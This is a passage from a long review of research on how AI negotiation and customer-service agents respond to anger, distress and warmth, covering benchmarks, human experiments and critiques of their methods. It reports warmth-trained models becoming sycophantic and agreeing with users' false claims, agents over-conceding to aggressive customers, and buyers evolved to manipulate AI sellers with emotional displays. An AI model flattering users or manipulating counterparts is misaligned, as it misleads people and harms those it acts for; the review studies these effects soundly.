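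But a general tendency to please can't explain why Qwen's sellers accommodated the buyer while its buyers held back, since both ran on the same model with the same urging to settle. Qwen may have learned from human writing that sellers serve customers. DeepSeek accommodated in both roles, so the difference between roles may be specific to Qwen. If other models show it too, it matters for the refund agent, which acts for the seller.

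The case for poor planning gets support from another part of TERMS-Bench. The researchers gave some models the correct odds for the program's hidden limit, urgency and stance, and then told them the true values. They measured how much of the gap this closed between each model's earnings and those of a near-optimal strategy. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing from either kind of help, which is what one would expect of a model that can't turn knowledge into strategy. Claude Opus 4.7 also gained almost nothing from the odds (1 per cent of the gap), but the true values more than closed it. (The near-optimal strategy had to work from odds, so a model that knows the truth has an advantage over it.)

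Opus 4.7 can therefore use a definite fact about the other side. It has more trouble bargaining on probabilities, which are usually all that emotions provide. The customer's fury makes it more likely that their threat to go to the bank is real, but the agent can't work out from it the smallest credit the customer would accept.

Hua and colleagues distinguish working out what the other side wants from predicting what it will do next, though both are often called "understanding". Qwen3-4B was right about 62 per cent of the time on the first and 54 per cent on the second. Among versions of the model that they had trained further, those that predicted the next move better also got better deals, while accuracy about preferences made little difference. Asking the original model to write out both judgements before acting lowered its average score from 0.45 to 0.35, though training it on such reasoning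 helped.

The defender's reply only partly succeeds, because understanding an emotion includes grasping what it will lead to. An agent that knows a customer is angry about being ignored, but can't foresee how they will react to a third stock apology, has a gap in its understanding as well as in its planning.

### Results on stronger models

Some newer models bargain much better than those in the car and house sales. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used exercises from business school negotiation courses. In a job offer with several terms, 23 pairs of trained students reached 87 per cent of the greatest possible joint gain on average. Two copies of GPT-5 negotiating with each other reached 96 per cent, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80 per cent.

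The researchers then added software that tracked the other side's likely preferences and set goals for each round. Opus 4.5 rose to 90 per cent, while GPT-5 improved less, to 97. This supports the idea that weaker agents lack planning. In the car sale, by contrast, the trade plans covered only one offer at a time, and they failed. Joint gain doesn't measure how much each side profited, as in the laptop example, but Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-5 bargain directly against students, and it did at least as well as they did.

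Hua and colleagues tested two later models on six tasks, with scores from 0 to 1:

| Task | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Buying in an online marketplace | 0.727 | 0.985 |
| Haggling over a Craigslist item | 0.577 | 0.746 |
| Agreeing a meeting time | 0.643 | 0.702 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.488 | 0.559 |
| Negotiating a job contract | 0.579 | 0.590 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.663 | 0.665 |

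GPT-5.5 gained most in the two tasks about a single price, and in one of them, the marketplace, it captured nearly everything available. It improved much less in the last three tasks, which require trading one thing for another. Those tasks use a different scoring formula, so the sizes of the gains aren't strictly comparable. Still, the refund case is closer to the job contract than to the marketplace, because the shop and the customer have to settle a repair, a credit, an apology and a threatened bank dispute all at once.

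## How much agents concede to anger and distress

Experiments on emotion in bargaining between AI agents often combine two questions: how an agent behaves when instructed to be angry, and how much an agent concedes when the other side is angry. If the laptop buyer's agent is instructed to be furious and walks out over a price it could afford, the result shows how the instruction affected the buyer's agent, but not whether the seller's agent would have lowered its price. The refund agent faces the second situation, since many customers will be angry but the shop has no reason to make its agent angry.

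### Agents with instructions to act angry

Luca and colleagues tested both at once. They gave the buyer's agent and the seller's agent an emotion each to act out (anger, fear, sadness, surprise or happiness) or none, which makes 36 pairs. Each pair bargained over 350 real products, from a $6 grocery item to a $12.5 million property. Buyer and seller always ran on the same model, which was GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-R1. Newer models have since replaced all five. These are the averages by the buyer's emotion:

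| Buyer's emotion | Deal | Buyer walked away | No result in time | Length in turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.39% | 87% | 12% | 6.1 |
| Fear | 3.52% | 55% | 42% | 13.9 |
| Sadness | 6.35% | 59% | 35% | 11.8 |
| Surprise | 13.09% | 56% | 31% | 12.7 |
| None | 15.33% | 57% | 28% | 10.6 |
| Happiness | 28.91% | 30% | 41% | 13.6 |

The buyer's agent decides whether to accept or walk away, so these deal rates mostly reflect how an agent acts when told to be angry. It exaggerates how an angry person would act. Human anger also makes agreement less likely, but even the most frustrated pairs in the basketball jersey disputes settled about two-thirds of the time.

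The word "anger" alone seems to be enough to make buyers close far fewer deals. The full prompt also advised angry agents to "resist aggressive discount requests", which reads as if Luca and colleagues had written it for sellers rather than buyers. When they removed the advice and left only the emotion, angry buyers still closed about 0.4 per cent of deals and happy ones about 29 per cent.

All the deal rates understate how often agents agreed when a deal was possible, because in half of the negotiations the buyer's budget was below the seller's cost and no price suited both sides. In the other half, the budget was 20 per cent above the retail price. Two agents that always respected their limits could therefore reach agreement at most 50 per cent of the time. Happy buyers closed about 58 per cent of the deals open to them, or slightly less, since a few agents did break their limits.

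Even with the larger budget, which was more than the full list price, angry buyers almost always left without a deal. But buyers without an emotion closed only about 31 per cent of the possible deals, so the agents were weak negotiators to begin with.

### Anger without an instruction to show it

A firm's agent is more likely to read a long, bitter email thread before making a decision than to be ordered to be furious. Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, tested something closer to the email thread. They asked a model to imagine a scene that would make it angry, anxious, sad or happy, without naming the emotion, and left the scene in the conversation while the model played a card game.

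The game was the Iowa Gambling Task, which psychologists use to study how people learn from losses. The player draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card, but their large penalties lose the player money in the long run. The other two pay $50 a card and earn the player money overall. A good player starts by trying all four decks and gradually moves to the $50 ones.

On average, the imagined scenes made no reliable difference to how well the models played, but anger had effects in some set-ups. When GPT-oss-20b kept written notes on its strategy, it was more likely to stick with bad decks after a poor start if it was angry. In the simplest set-up, Qwen2.5-7B settled on one deck about 11 rounds earlier when angry, while GPT-oss-20b settled later. These are small models, and Ho and colleagues compared many combinations of model and set-up, so some differences may be due to chance.

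Anger in the background barely changed these agents' results, whereas buyers told to act angry reached a deal only 0.39 per cent of the time. The comparison is loose because the tasks and most of the models differ, but it suggests that the angry buyers were playing a role that included walking out. The card game has no other player, so it can't show how an agent responds to someone else's anger.

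### Whether the angry buyers won larger price cuts

Luca and colleagues also measured how fast sellers cut their prices, as a share of the product's price per round. The rate was 0.127 when buyers were angry, 0.083 when they were sad, 0.063 when they had no emotion and 0.045 when they were happy. Sellers seem to have conceded almost three times as fast to anger as to happiness, which resembles the human result from Amsterdam.

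The resemblance is much weaker than it looks. In the concession slope, the intermediate prices cancel out:

slope = (first price − last price) ÷ number of rounds

Suppose the laptop seller comes down from $1,000 to $880. The slope is $40 per round if the talks last three rounds but only $10 if they last twelve, although the seller gives up $120 either way. Talks with angry buyers were less than half as long as talks with happy ones, so one would expect a steeper slope with angry buyers even if the buyer's mood had no effect on the total.

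Multiplying each average slope by the average length gives a rough estimate of the total concession. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, it is about $894,000 with angry buyers and $898,000 with happy ones. For GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the two totals are within 10 per cent of each other, and for GPT-3.5-Turbo the angry total is 17 per cent higher. DeepSeek-R1 is the exception, with a total about 75 per cent higher for angry buyers. In most of the models, then, sellers reached a similar price sooner with an angry buyer. They may have hurried because of the anger, but sellers who always make their largest cuts early would produce the same figures.

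The totals are so large because of the houses. Luca and colleagues say they calculated the 0.127 and the other ratios by dividing each slope by the product's retail price. But dividing their dollar slopes by these ratios gives about $1.5 million nearly every time, so they seem to have used one average price for all products. A 1 per cent cut on a $5 million house ($50,000) then counts over 3,000 times as much as halving the price of a $30 bottle of shampoo. Only 30 of the 350 products are real estate, but they must dominate the result. The $1.5 million is itself puzzling, because even if all 30 properties cost as much as the most expensive one, they would contribute only about $1.07 million to an average over 350 products, and the other categories are far cheaper.

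The angry buyers also gained almost nothing from the price cuts, because their average discount in the few deals they completed was close to zero. The steep cuts must therefore have come in talks that failed. Fearful buyers got the largest discount when they closed a deal, 17 per cent against 10 per cent for happy buyers, but they closed so few deals that they saved less overall. Averaged over every negotiation, including the failures, fearful buyers saved about 0.6 per cent of the list price and happy buyers about 2.9 per cent.

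Angry sellers cut their prices faster than any others (a slope of 0.118, against 0.037 for happy sellers), even though their instructions told them to be firm and angry people usually concede less. The slope has the same faults here, so this is weak evidence that anger makes an AI seller concede more.

### Sellers facing angry and sad buyers

*EvoEmo* (Long, Xu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the response to another party's emotion, because it varied only the buyer's. It used 20 scenarios from a collection of Craigslist negotiations, with goods and rentals priced between $50 and $5,000. GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 each played buyer and seller against all three models, for nine pairings. The buyer had no assigned emotion, one emotion throughout, or a changing sequence of emotions. According to the paper, the sellers received no emotional instruction.

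Buyers who stayed angry or disgusted often got better prices than buyers with no assigned emotion, but the effect depended on the seller's model:

- GPT-5-mini sellers gave way more to anger and disgust, and held up well against sadness and fear.
- DeepSeek-V3.1 sellers gave way more to sadness and fear. Even so, only GPT-5-mini buyers clearly gained from using emotion against them.
- Gemini-2.5-Pro sellers hardly responded to any single negative emotion.

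In EvoEmo, negative emotions also made talks more likely to fail than positive ones did. Luca and colleagues found the same pattern, but their deal rates fell almost to zero under anger, a far larger drop than any in EvoEmo.

A search that imitates natural selection produced the changing sequences. A buyer's policy is mainly a table called the emotion transition matrix, which has seven rows and seven columns. Each row stands for the buyer's current emotion and gives the chance of each emotion coming next. If the row for anger has 0.3 under sadness, an angry buyer has a 30 per cent chance of turning sad in its next message. The program picks the next emotion at random using these chances and adds a line such as "You feel [angry]" to the buyer's prompt.

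Every policy gets a reward for each negotiation:

R = α × b ÷ (1 + log T)

Here b is the share of the seller's possible profit that the buyer has bargained away, T is the number of turns, and α is a fixed weight. The reward is zero if there is no deal. In the laptop sale, the asking price is $1,000 and the seller's cost is $600, so a deal at $800 gives b = 200 ÷ 400, or 0.5. If that deal takes six turns, α is 1 and the logarithm is natural, the reward is 0.5 ÷ 2.79, or about 0.18. A deal at $750 after twelve turns has almost the same reward, because the six extra turns offset the extra $50 the buyer saves. The search therefore favours buyers who get a low price quickly.

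It works as follows:

1. The program creates 20 policies with random sequences of emotions, lets each one bargain, and calculates its reward.
2. It keeps the best quarter and picks parents for the rest, favouring those with high rewards.
3. It swaps parts of the parents' sequences and replaces some emotions at random.
4. It counts how often each emotion follows another in the new sequences and moves the matrix towards those counts.
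5. It repeats this for up to five generations.

The fourth step gives the old matrix 70 per cent of the weight and the new sequences 30 per cent. If anger led to sadness 20 per cent of the time in the old matrix and 60 per cent of the time in the new sequences, the updated chance is about 32 per cent (0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 60).

The evolved buyers saved the most money in all nine pairings, reached a deal nearly every time and needed fewer turns. They also got better prices from the Gemini sellers, which had resisted every fixed emotion. Long and colleagues attribute these results to the buyers adapting their emotions to the situation.

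The matrix gives only limited support to that conclusion, because it bases the buyer's next emotion on the buyer's last one, regardless of what the seller has just offered. An evolved buyer may have settled on a pattern of emotions that works against one particular seller. The wording of its messages can still respond to the seller, because the model writing them is given the whole conversation.

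The test also favoured the evolved buyers because they faced the same sellers as during the search. The search adjusted the randomness of the buyers' replies as well as their emotions. A fairer comparison would give an unemotional buyer the same number of attempts to improve, for instance by evolving its opening offers.

### What else could have lowered the price

The results for fixed emotions don't depend on the search, but they have other problems. The seller's prompt, as Long and colleagues print it, has a line for the seller's "primary emotional state". That line may have been set to neutral, but several sellers in the sample conversations sound miserable. One tells the buyer of a used car, "It truly breaks my heart to hear that", and then mentions being in a tough spot too. If some sellers were acting out sadness, the experiment did not isolate the effect of the buyer's emotion. The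 prompt also forbids the seller to raise its price and tells it to consider meeting halfway once the gap is small, which pushes prices down whatever the buyer's mood.

A buyer's emotion could also change its offers. Van Kleef's program made the same offers whatever emotion it displayed, but in EvoEmo the buyer's model generated both the words and the offers. In two sample conversations about the same $120 chandelier, a tearful buyer opens at $60, says that paying $85 would mean skipping meals, and gets it for $100, while a buyer who calmly mentions being short of money opens at $104 and pays $108. The tears may have lowered the price by $8, but an opening offer $44 lower could easily explain the difference.

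Some of the concessions are mistakes. In one conversation, a seller turns down $600 for a road bike and then names $500 as its best and final price. The buyer replies that it is relieved they could agree on $600, and the researchers' monitoring agent records a breakdown. Average savings don't show whether a seller responded to distress or lost track of the numbers.

In TERMS-Bench, which fixed each offer before choosing its tone, an informative tone worsened the agents' results only slightly. But that tone expressed goodwill or pressure, not anger or distress.

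### Service agents with upset customers

A seller's agent mainly has to avoid selling below cost, whereas a service agent has to apply a policy to a customer who may have been wronged. Several benchmarks published in 2026 test how service agents handle this, with a language model playing the customer.

For *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?*, Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) built 2,500 complaints from real exchanges between customers and companies on the platform X. A simulated customer knows the whole story but reveals it gradually. The agent sees the company's record of the case and may offer goodwill, meaning compensation beyond what the company owes. GPT-5 then grades how fairly the agent treated the customer, how well it ran the process and how suitable the remedy was.

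Most of the agents made goodwill offers too soon. Qwen3-32B made its first offer in its opening reply in 92 per cent of conversations, when the customer had revealed about 19 per cent of the details. GPT-4o mini did so in 63 per cent, and the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 31 per cent. In the refund case, such an agent would offer store credit before learning about the two ignored messages. Since the offer comes before the customer can push back, it looks more like a habit than a response to mounting pressure.

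Higher spending on goodwill did not lead to better treatment. Qwen3-32B offered 40 per cent more goodwill than DeepSeek-V4-Pro but got clearly lower grades. Most models could tell serious complaints from minor ones, since they offered more for the serious ones. Ng and colleagues conclude that the agents understand the complaints fairly well but don't use that understanding to handle them well over several turns. The car sale experiments produced a similar finding about preferences.

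Ng and colleagues also varied the customer's manner. Agents tended to wait passively when customers were passive, and very aggressive customers could push them into accommodating too much. This is the most direct evidence in the service tests that anger affects how an agent responds. The scenarios didn't include the companies' full policy manuals, so "too much" is a judgement about good service and doesn't mean that the agent broke a written rule such as a $100 limit.

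Training can change an agent's habit of paying early. After Ng and colleagues trained the small Qwen3-8B on good examples, the average amount it paid in goodwill fell by almost half, and the share of customers who accepted a resolution rose from 79 to 96 per cent. So at least some of the money had not been needed to calm customers.

*τ-Emotion-Bench* (Singh, Saeidi and colleagues, 2026) adds written policies and software tools for taking real actions. It gave agents 580 tasks, such as changing a flight or a phone plan, in ten settings. The simulated customer may be angry, afraid, disgusted, sad or pleased, and can end the conversation if dissatisfied. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the best average with the main simulated customer, completing 56 per cent of tasks, but it succeeded in all three attempts on only 32 per cent of them.

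Policy violations were common, and in the worst telecom condition the rate reached about 91 per cent even for the stronger models. The details of the failures suggest a cause other than the customers' emotions. Agents misread the request, took steps in the wrong order or entered the wrong details, and they would probably make the same mistakes with cheerful customers. Breaches of policy and poor interaction together made up only 4 to 10 per cent of the faults in each setting, and neglect of the customer's feelings less than 1.7 per cent.

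Singh and colleagues wrote a version of every task without the emotion, which could show how much emotion adds to the agents' failure rate. But their main scores come only from emotional customers, so they measure only how often agents fail with such customers.

*PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models, including the strongest, and includes customer service tasks that score an agent on whether it reaches the outcome the written policy requires and uses its tools properly. On these tasks, Gemini 3.8 scored 94 out of 100, Claude Fable 5.1 88, Claude Opus 5.5 86, GPT-6 Astra 83 and MiniMax M3 23. The customers differed in their expectations and behaviour, but anger was not a separate condition, so the scores don't measure how these models respond to it. They do make it unlikely that a leading model would routinely ignore a clear refund rule.

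Holding firm while staying kind may be harder than following a rule. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models and found that they comforted people and built rapport well but struggled to maintain a boundary under pressure. In the boundary scenes, a good outcome is a refusal that leaves the user less frustrated and still willing to talk. However, the score tracks only the simulated user's negative emotion and trust, so it does not measure how much a model concedes. A model might score badly because it refused clumsily, or score well because it gave the user everything.

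All of these tests depend on the simulated customer. GLM-5.3 completed 52 per cent of the *τ-Emotion-Bench* tasks when one model played the customer and 79 per cent when another did. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) describes a "benevolence bias" that makes simulated users more cooperative than real ones, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that they are unreliable substitutes for people in such tests. A real customer who has lost $300 may keep pushing long after a simulated one would have accepted an apology and a repair.

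### Inference, association or trained accommodation

A seller's agent may lower its price for an angry buyer for at least three reasons. It may infer that the buyer's limit is lower than it had estimated. It may be repeating a pattern learned from human writing, where angry words and concessions tend to go together. Or post-training may have taught it to please anyone who is unhappy.

Van Kleef and colleagues had good evidence that people draw inferences from anger, because anger mattered much less once the buyer was making generous offers. Neither Luca and colleagues nor Long and colleagues made that comparison. TERMS-Bench has a similar one, in which an informative tone reduced agents' earnings by less when they could also see a normal market price. We would expect this if agents rely on tone when they have little other information. But the tone had been reducing their earnings, so if they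 were drawing inferences from it, the inferences were poor.

The differences between sellers in EvoEmo fit learned association somewhat better than they fit reasoning about the buyer's limit. If GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 were both estimating that limit, it is hard to see why one would respond to anger and the other to sadness. Long and colleagues themselves think that models have learned to associate emotional language with particular stances, so an emotional message steers the reply. This explanation isn't certain, because two models estimating the limit could still interpret the same outburst differently, as two people can.

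Sadness makes the question harder, because a sad buyer often states a limit. The used car buyer says $2,000 is "literally all I have left" but ends up paying $2,500. A seller could reasonably believe the first claim, but would be mistaken to believe a similar one after the buyer has offered more than $2,000. A seller that reasons about limits should give less weight to each new plea.

Trained accommodation explains the early goodwill offers well, and it would also explain why different training reduced them. It doesn't explain why GPT-5-mini sellers resisted sadness, the emotion that should most sway a model trained to comfort people. The explanation may differ from model to model.

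An experiment could distinguish the three explanations by keeping the buyer's offers the same and changing what its anger reveals. A seller's agent would bargain over the laptop with a program that follows a fixed series of offers. The messages would be neutral, angry about the price, or equally angry about something irrelevant, such as a football result. In half of the runs, the seller's instructions would also say, truthfully, that the buyer is a program that accepts any price up to $900. Anger then reveals nothing about what the buyer will accept, and a seller that reasons about limits should ask for $900 whatever the buyer's mood. Researchers would run the whole experiment on a model before and after post-training. The three explanations predict different results:

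| Test | Inference about limits | Learned association | Trained accommodation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller knows that the buyer accepts up to $900 | Anger has no effect | Anger still lowers the price | Anger still lowers the price |
| The buyer is angry about a football result | Little or no effect | Price still falls | Price still falls |
| The same model before post-training | Effect depends on how well it can reason | Effect already present | Little or no effect |

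Adding a sad buyer would help separate the last two columns, since accommodation should extend to anyone unhappy, while a learned association could be specific to anger. Outside researchers can compare a model before and after post-training only if its developer has released both versions, which rules out Claude, GPT and Gemini. The version before post-training also follows instructions poorly, so it would need a few sample negotiations to continue from, and none of them could show a seller conceding to an angry buyer.

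## Appeasement, harshness and warmth in disputes

An agent selling a laptop mostly goes wrong by being too soft or too firm about the price. In a dispute, the two sides also accuse each other, and one of them may want an apology more than money. The agent's tone matters much more here, because a harsh reply can end the talks and a soothing one can confirm a false claim.

### People and models in the jersey dispute

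Rakshit and colleagues took the jersey conversations from a collection called KODIS. The buyer paid $75 for what they thought was a Kobe Bryant championship jersey for a terminally ill nephew. The buyer and seller have to settle how much the seller refunds, whether each takes down their bad review of the other, and whether each apologises. Either can walk away.

A good settlement depends on what matters most to each side. A buyer who mainly cares about their reputation could give up the refund in return for an apology and the removal of the seller's review, neither of which costs the seller any money. An agent that treats the buyer's anger only as a demand for $75 will miss that deal.

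Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, gave the same dispute to AI agents. They compared 248 of the human conversations with 250 simulated ones for each of four models, with the same model playing both sides:

| Negotiators | Walked away | Average rounds | Anger score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13% | 5.5 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 6.6 | 0.47 |
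| GPT-4.1-mini | 18% | 8.3 | 0.47 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 53% | 11.6 | 0.50 |
| Claude-3.7-Sonnet | 0% | 7.3 | 0.65 |

All four models scored higher for angry wording than people did, but a model's overall score was a poor guide to how often it walked away. Claude had the highest score and almost always settled, while Gemini scored only slightly higher than GPT-4.1 but walked away more than twice as often. Within each model, angry conversations may still fail more often, as they do among people.

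Kwon and colleagues scored anger with a small language model trained to recognise emotions, which rated each message between 0 and 1. They plotted the ratings from the start of each conversation to the end, scaled every conversation to the same length, and measured the area under the line. If four messages score 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, the midpoints between neighbouring scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the area is their average, about 0.57. They also compared the shapes of the lines. People's anger rose and fell in many different ways, whereas the lines for conversations by the same model were much more alike.

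The ratings are doubtful. In a sample conversation between two copies of Claude, the buyer thanks the seller for offering to remove a review and adds, "I don't need a refund if you could please apologize". This message scored 0.87, while one in which the seller refuses both an apology and a refund scored 0.15. The classifier may be giving high scores to complaints about reviews and reputation, which come up in most of the messages in that conversation. Claude's high score could therefore partly reflect the topic of its messages rather than their hostility.

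A sample conversation from GPT-4.1 is more clearly harsh. The seller calls the buyer's demands unreasonable and later writes, "Your stubbornness is costing us both". In the ninth message, the buyer offers to accept a partial refund and remove their review if the seller removes theirs. The seller holds out for an apology, then accepts the same terms seven messages later. Neither side mentions the nephew's illness, which is the obvious explanation for the buyer's anger.

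Claude's tactics were the most like people's. Kwon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label each statement by what it did, such as give a fact, explain a need, cite a rule or make a threat, and Claude's mix was very close to the human one. Its settlements were also about as unequal as people's, with an average gap of 34 points between the two sides' scores. People walked away in 13 per cent of cases and Claude almost never did, so some of its agents probably accepted deals that a person would have refused, which an agent can do while still sounding angry.

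The prompt also gave each agent a personality, described with three adjectives for each of five standard traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, and used "very" or "a bit" to make a trait stronger or weaker. The researchers matched the agents' mix of personalities to that of the human participants, but this didn't produce human-like variety in how anger developed. Kwon and colleagues didn't test agents without assigned personalities, so it is unclear how much of the harshness came from the models and how much from agents acting out a disagreeable character. The prompts also told agents to negotiate more assertively on the issues they valued most.

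### Reading anger in other people's disputes

The human KODIS conversations suggest that models are fairly good at detecting the other side's mood, so their harsh replies may not come from a failure to detect it. Rakshit and colleagues found that the average anger GPT-4o detected in a conversation had a correlation of 0.54 with the frustration the two sides reported afterwards. The correlation was 0.29 for T5, an older model trained to recognise emotion in tweets. T5 labelled "I have proof, and you're not willing to look at it" as joy, perhaps because it had no neutral label and judged every line by itself.

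Rakshit and colleagues also used the emotion scores to estimate how satisfied each side was with the result, the fairness of the process, the relationship and their own conduct. In a sample of 406 disputes, GPT-4o's scores explained 27 per cent of the variation in satisfaction on average, and almost half of the variation in buyers' feelings about the process and the relationship. T5's scores explained 11 per cent on average. In an earlier study of ordinary negotiations, recognised anger explained only about 5 per cent of the variation in satisfaction.

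The scores cover the whole conversation, so "predict" overstates what they do. A buyer who writes "thank you so much" after getting a refund will probably report being satisfied. An agent would need a forecast from the first few messages, while it can still change course. That may be possible, since the emotions in successful and failed disputes began to diverge after the first round, but Rakshit and colleagues didn't test this.

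GPT-4o could identify much of the anger in other people's disputes, while GPT-4.1, a later model from the same company, answered blame with more blame when it had to take part. The two studies gave the models different tasks, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they make it unlikely that GPT-4.1 was harsh because it failed to recognise anger. Similarly, agents in the car sale knew what the other side wanted but didn't use that knowledge well.

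### Whether warmth makes an agent less reliable

Among the human pairs, sellers who stayed calm and showed compassion settled more often, so a shop might want to train its agent to be warmer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested what else such training changes. They took replies from real chatbot conversations, made them sound warmer while trying to keep the content the same, and trained five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on the results. They then tested the original and warm versions of the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

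The warm versions gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by 7.4 percentage points on average. (The range in the abstract is 10 to 30 points, but the average increases on the four sets of questions were between 4.9 and 8.6.) The gap widened to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness and narrowed to 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model. Anger made no reliable difference. When users suggested a wrong answer, the warm versions' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

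Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the warm models' extra errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest, which did worse on the knowledge test. The warm models' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length still left a gap of 7.0 points in error rate. The researchers also trained three of the models on cold, direct versions of the same replies. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the originals' to 3 points above, so extra training alone did not cause the warm models' errors.

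Suppose the headphone customer is sad instead of furious, and writes that they are sure the shop allows refunds for sixty days. An agent with this kind of warmth training would be more likely to agree with them. The shop would then have to pay a refund it doesn't owe or contradict what its agent said.

The questions had factual answers and no money at stake, so the results don't show that warm agents make larger offers. Ibrahim and colleagues also count validating language as part of warmth. A model that has learned to tell people their feelings make sense may also tell them their facts are right. It is unclear whether sympathy without validation would have the same effect. Steering Claude away from warmth reduced sycophancy but made it harsher.

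### Warmth and dominance in the MIT competition

In a much larger test, warmth helped agents bargain. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes an MIT competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. The 451 agents bargained with one another 180,098 times, over the price of a table or chair, a rental contract or a job offer. OpenAI provided access to the models, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

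GPT-4.5 scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and sympathetic and showing a non-judgemental understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being assertive and pressing one's own interests. An agent could score high on both. The researchers then fitted this equation for outcomes such as the agent's gain, with a similar one for whether it reached a deal:

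outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

Here β₁ measures how the outcome differs between agents with the same dominance but different warmth, and β₂ does the same for dominance. The results were:

| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a deal | More often | Less often |
| Own gain on price, all negotiations | Larger | Larger |
| Own points on contracts, all negotiations | More | No clear effect |
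| Joint gain on contracts, all negotiations | Larger | No clear effect |
| Other side's satisfaction | Higher | No clear effect |
| Own points on contracts, deals only | Fewer | More |

The last row explains much of the rest of the table. Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, although on somewhat worse terms. If a warm laptop seller closes nine sales out of ten and gains $150 on each, while a ruthless one closes six out of ten and gains $200 on each, the warm seller averages $135 per attempt and the ruthless one $120.

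MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes "The Art of the Deal", an agent instructed to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, so it struggled to gain much for itself. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", was instructed to build rapport like a therapist and use what it learned from listening to get "every drop of value" out of the deal. It did well at reaching deals, gaining value for itself and satisfying the other side.

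The competition doesn't prove that warmth caused the better results. Participants wrote their own instructions, and those who told their agents to be warm may also have written better instructions in other ways. Warm agents asked more questions, and negotiations with more questions were more likely to end in a deal. Models in the house sale rarely asked what the other side needed, so warm instructions may have helped by prompting agents to ask. If so, a shop could get some of the benefit by telling its agent to ask what the customer wants, without making it more sympathetic.

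The other side was also always an AI agent, so the satisfaction ratings came from agents, though in a separate check such ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with people's. None of the negotiations was a dispute over a past wrong, and the agents had no earlier dealings to resent. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may stay even if the other is rude. A customer who has already paid for broken headphones is partly in that position, but threatening a bank dispute gives them another way to get their money back.

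The results of the competition and the warmth training study are compatible, because an agent can gain by keeping the other side in the negotiation and still lose by agreeing with too much of what it says. Instructions like those of "Therapist 2.0" are meant to keep the gain and avoid the loss by combining a warm manner with firm pursuit of the agent's own interests. This combination is easier to ask for when the other side is making an offer than when it is sad and wrong about the facts.

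### Whether a display has to be felt

Experiments with people suggest that a display of emotion can backfire when it looks false. Côté, Hideg and Van Kleef (2013), in *The consequences of faking anger in negotiations*, compared negotiators' faked anger with anger they felt. Pacific Standard's *Anger is a Valuable Negotiation Tool—If It’s Real* describes one of the two experiments, in which 140 students watched a 90-second video of a man responding to an advertisement for a used car. The man refused to pay the $3,500 asking price and offered $2,400. In one version the actor showed no emotion, in another he obviously faked anger by glaring and clenching his jaw, and in a third he had made himself angry by recalling something that had infuriated him.

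Students who saw the faked anger asked for a higher price than those who saw no emotion, and students who saw the real anger asked for a lower one. Côté and colleagues found that the faked anger reduced trust, while the real anger made the buyer seem tougher. But the real anger was also a performance, and it helped the actor because it looked genuine. He had summoned it on purpose, and it had nothing to do with the car.

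Hideg and van Kleef (2017) say in *When expressions of fake emotions elicit negative reactions* that people detect faked emotion from signs such as awkward timing and uneven facial movements. Typed messages lack these signs, which may be why angry messages in van Kleef's phone experiment had about the same effect whether or not the buyer was really angry.

Some people also mind faked emotion much less than others. Hideg and van Kleef measured how comfortable people were with contradictions. In a real charity appeal, fundraisers with a fake smile got smaller donations than those who were really happy, but only from people who were uncomfortable with contradictions. In a laboratory negotiation, faked anger lowered trust and raised demands only among these people.

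Faking anger may hurt a negotiator even after the deal. *Strategic consequences of emotional misrepresentation in negotiation* reports four studies in which it brought little advantage in the talks and did lasting damage to the negotiator's position. A shop that wants a customer to come back therefore has little reason to try it.

A related tactic is to keep changing emotions. The Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations* describes experiments in which people conceded more to someone who seemed emotionally inconsistent, because they felt less in control. The Program on Negotiation warns that nobody knows whether pretending to be unpredictable would work. Long and colleagues' evolved buyers also did well with changing emotions, but the sellers were models, which may have conceded for different reasons.

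These experiments all involved people on both sides. A customer who knows that an agent is an AI can suspect that "I'm so sorry" is insincere without studying its timing. The results for faked anger and the penalty for the AI label suggest that an agent should be careful with emotional displays that depend on the reader believing them.

### AI debt collectors

Good field evidence on how people respond to AI agents in stressful conversations is scarce. One of the best sources is debt collection, where many borrowers are short of money. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied a Chinese online lender that used both AI and human callers to collect late payments. Each month, the lender took a random tenth of its newly overdue debts above 300 yuan (about $42) and randomly assigned half to AI callers and half to human callers. People took over the AI callers'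 half after the fifth day.

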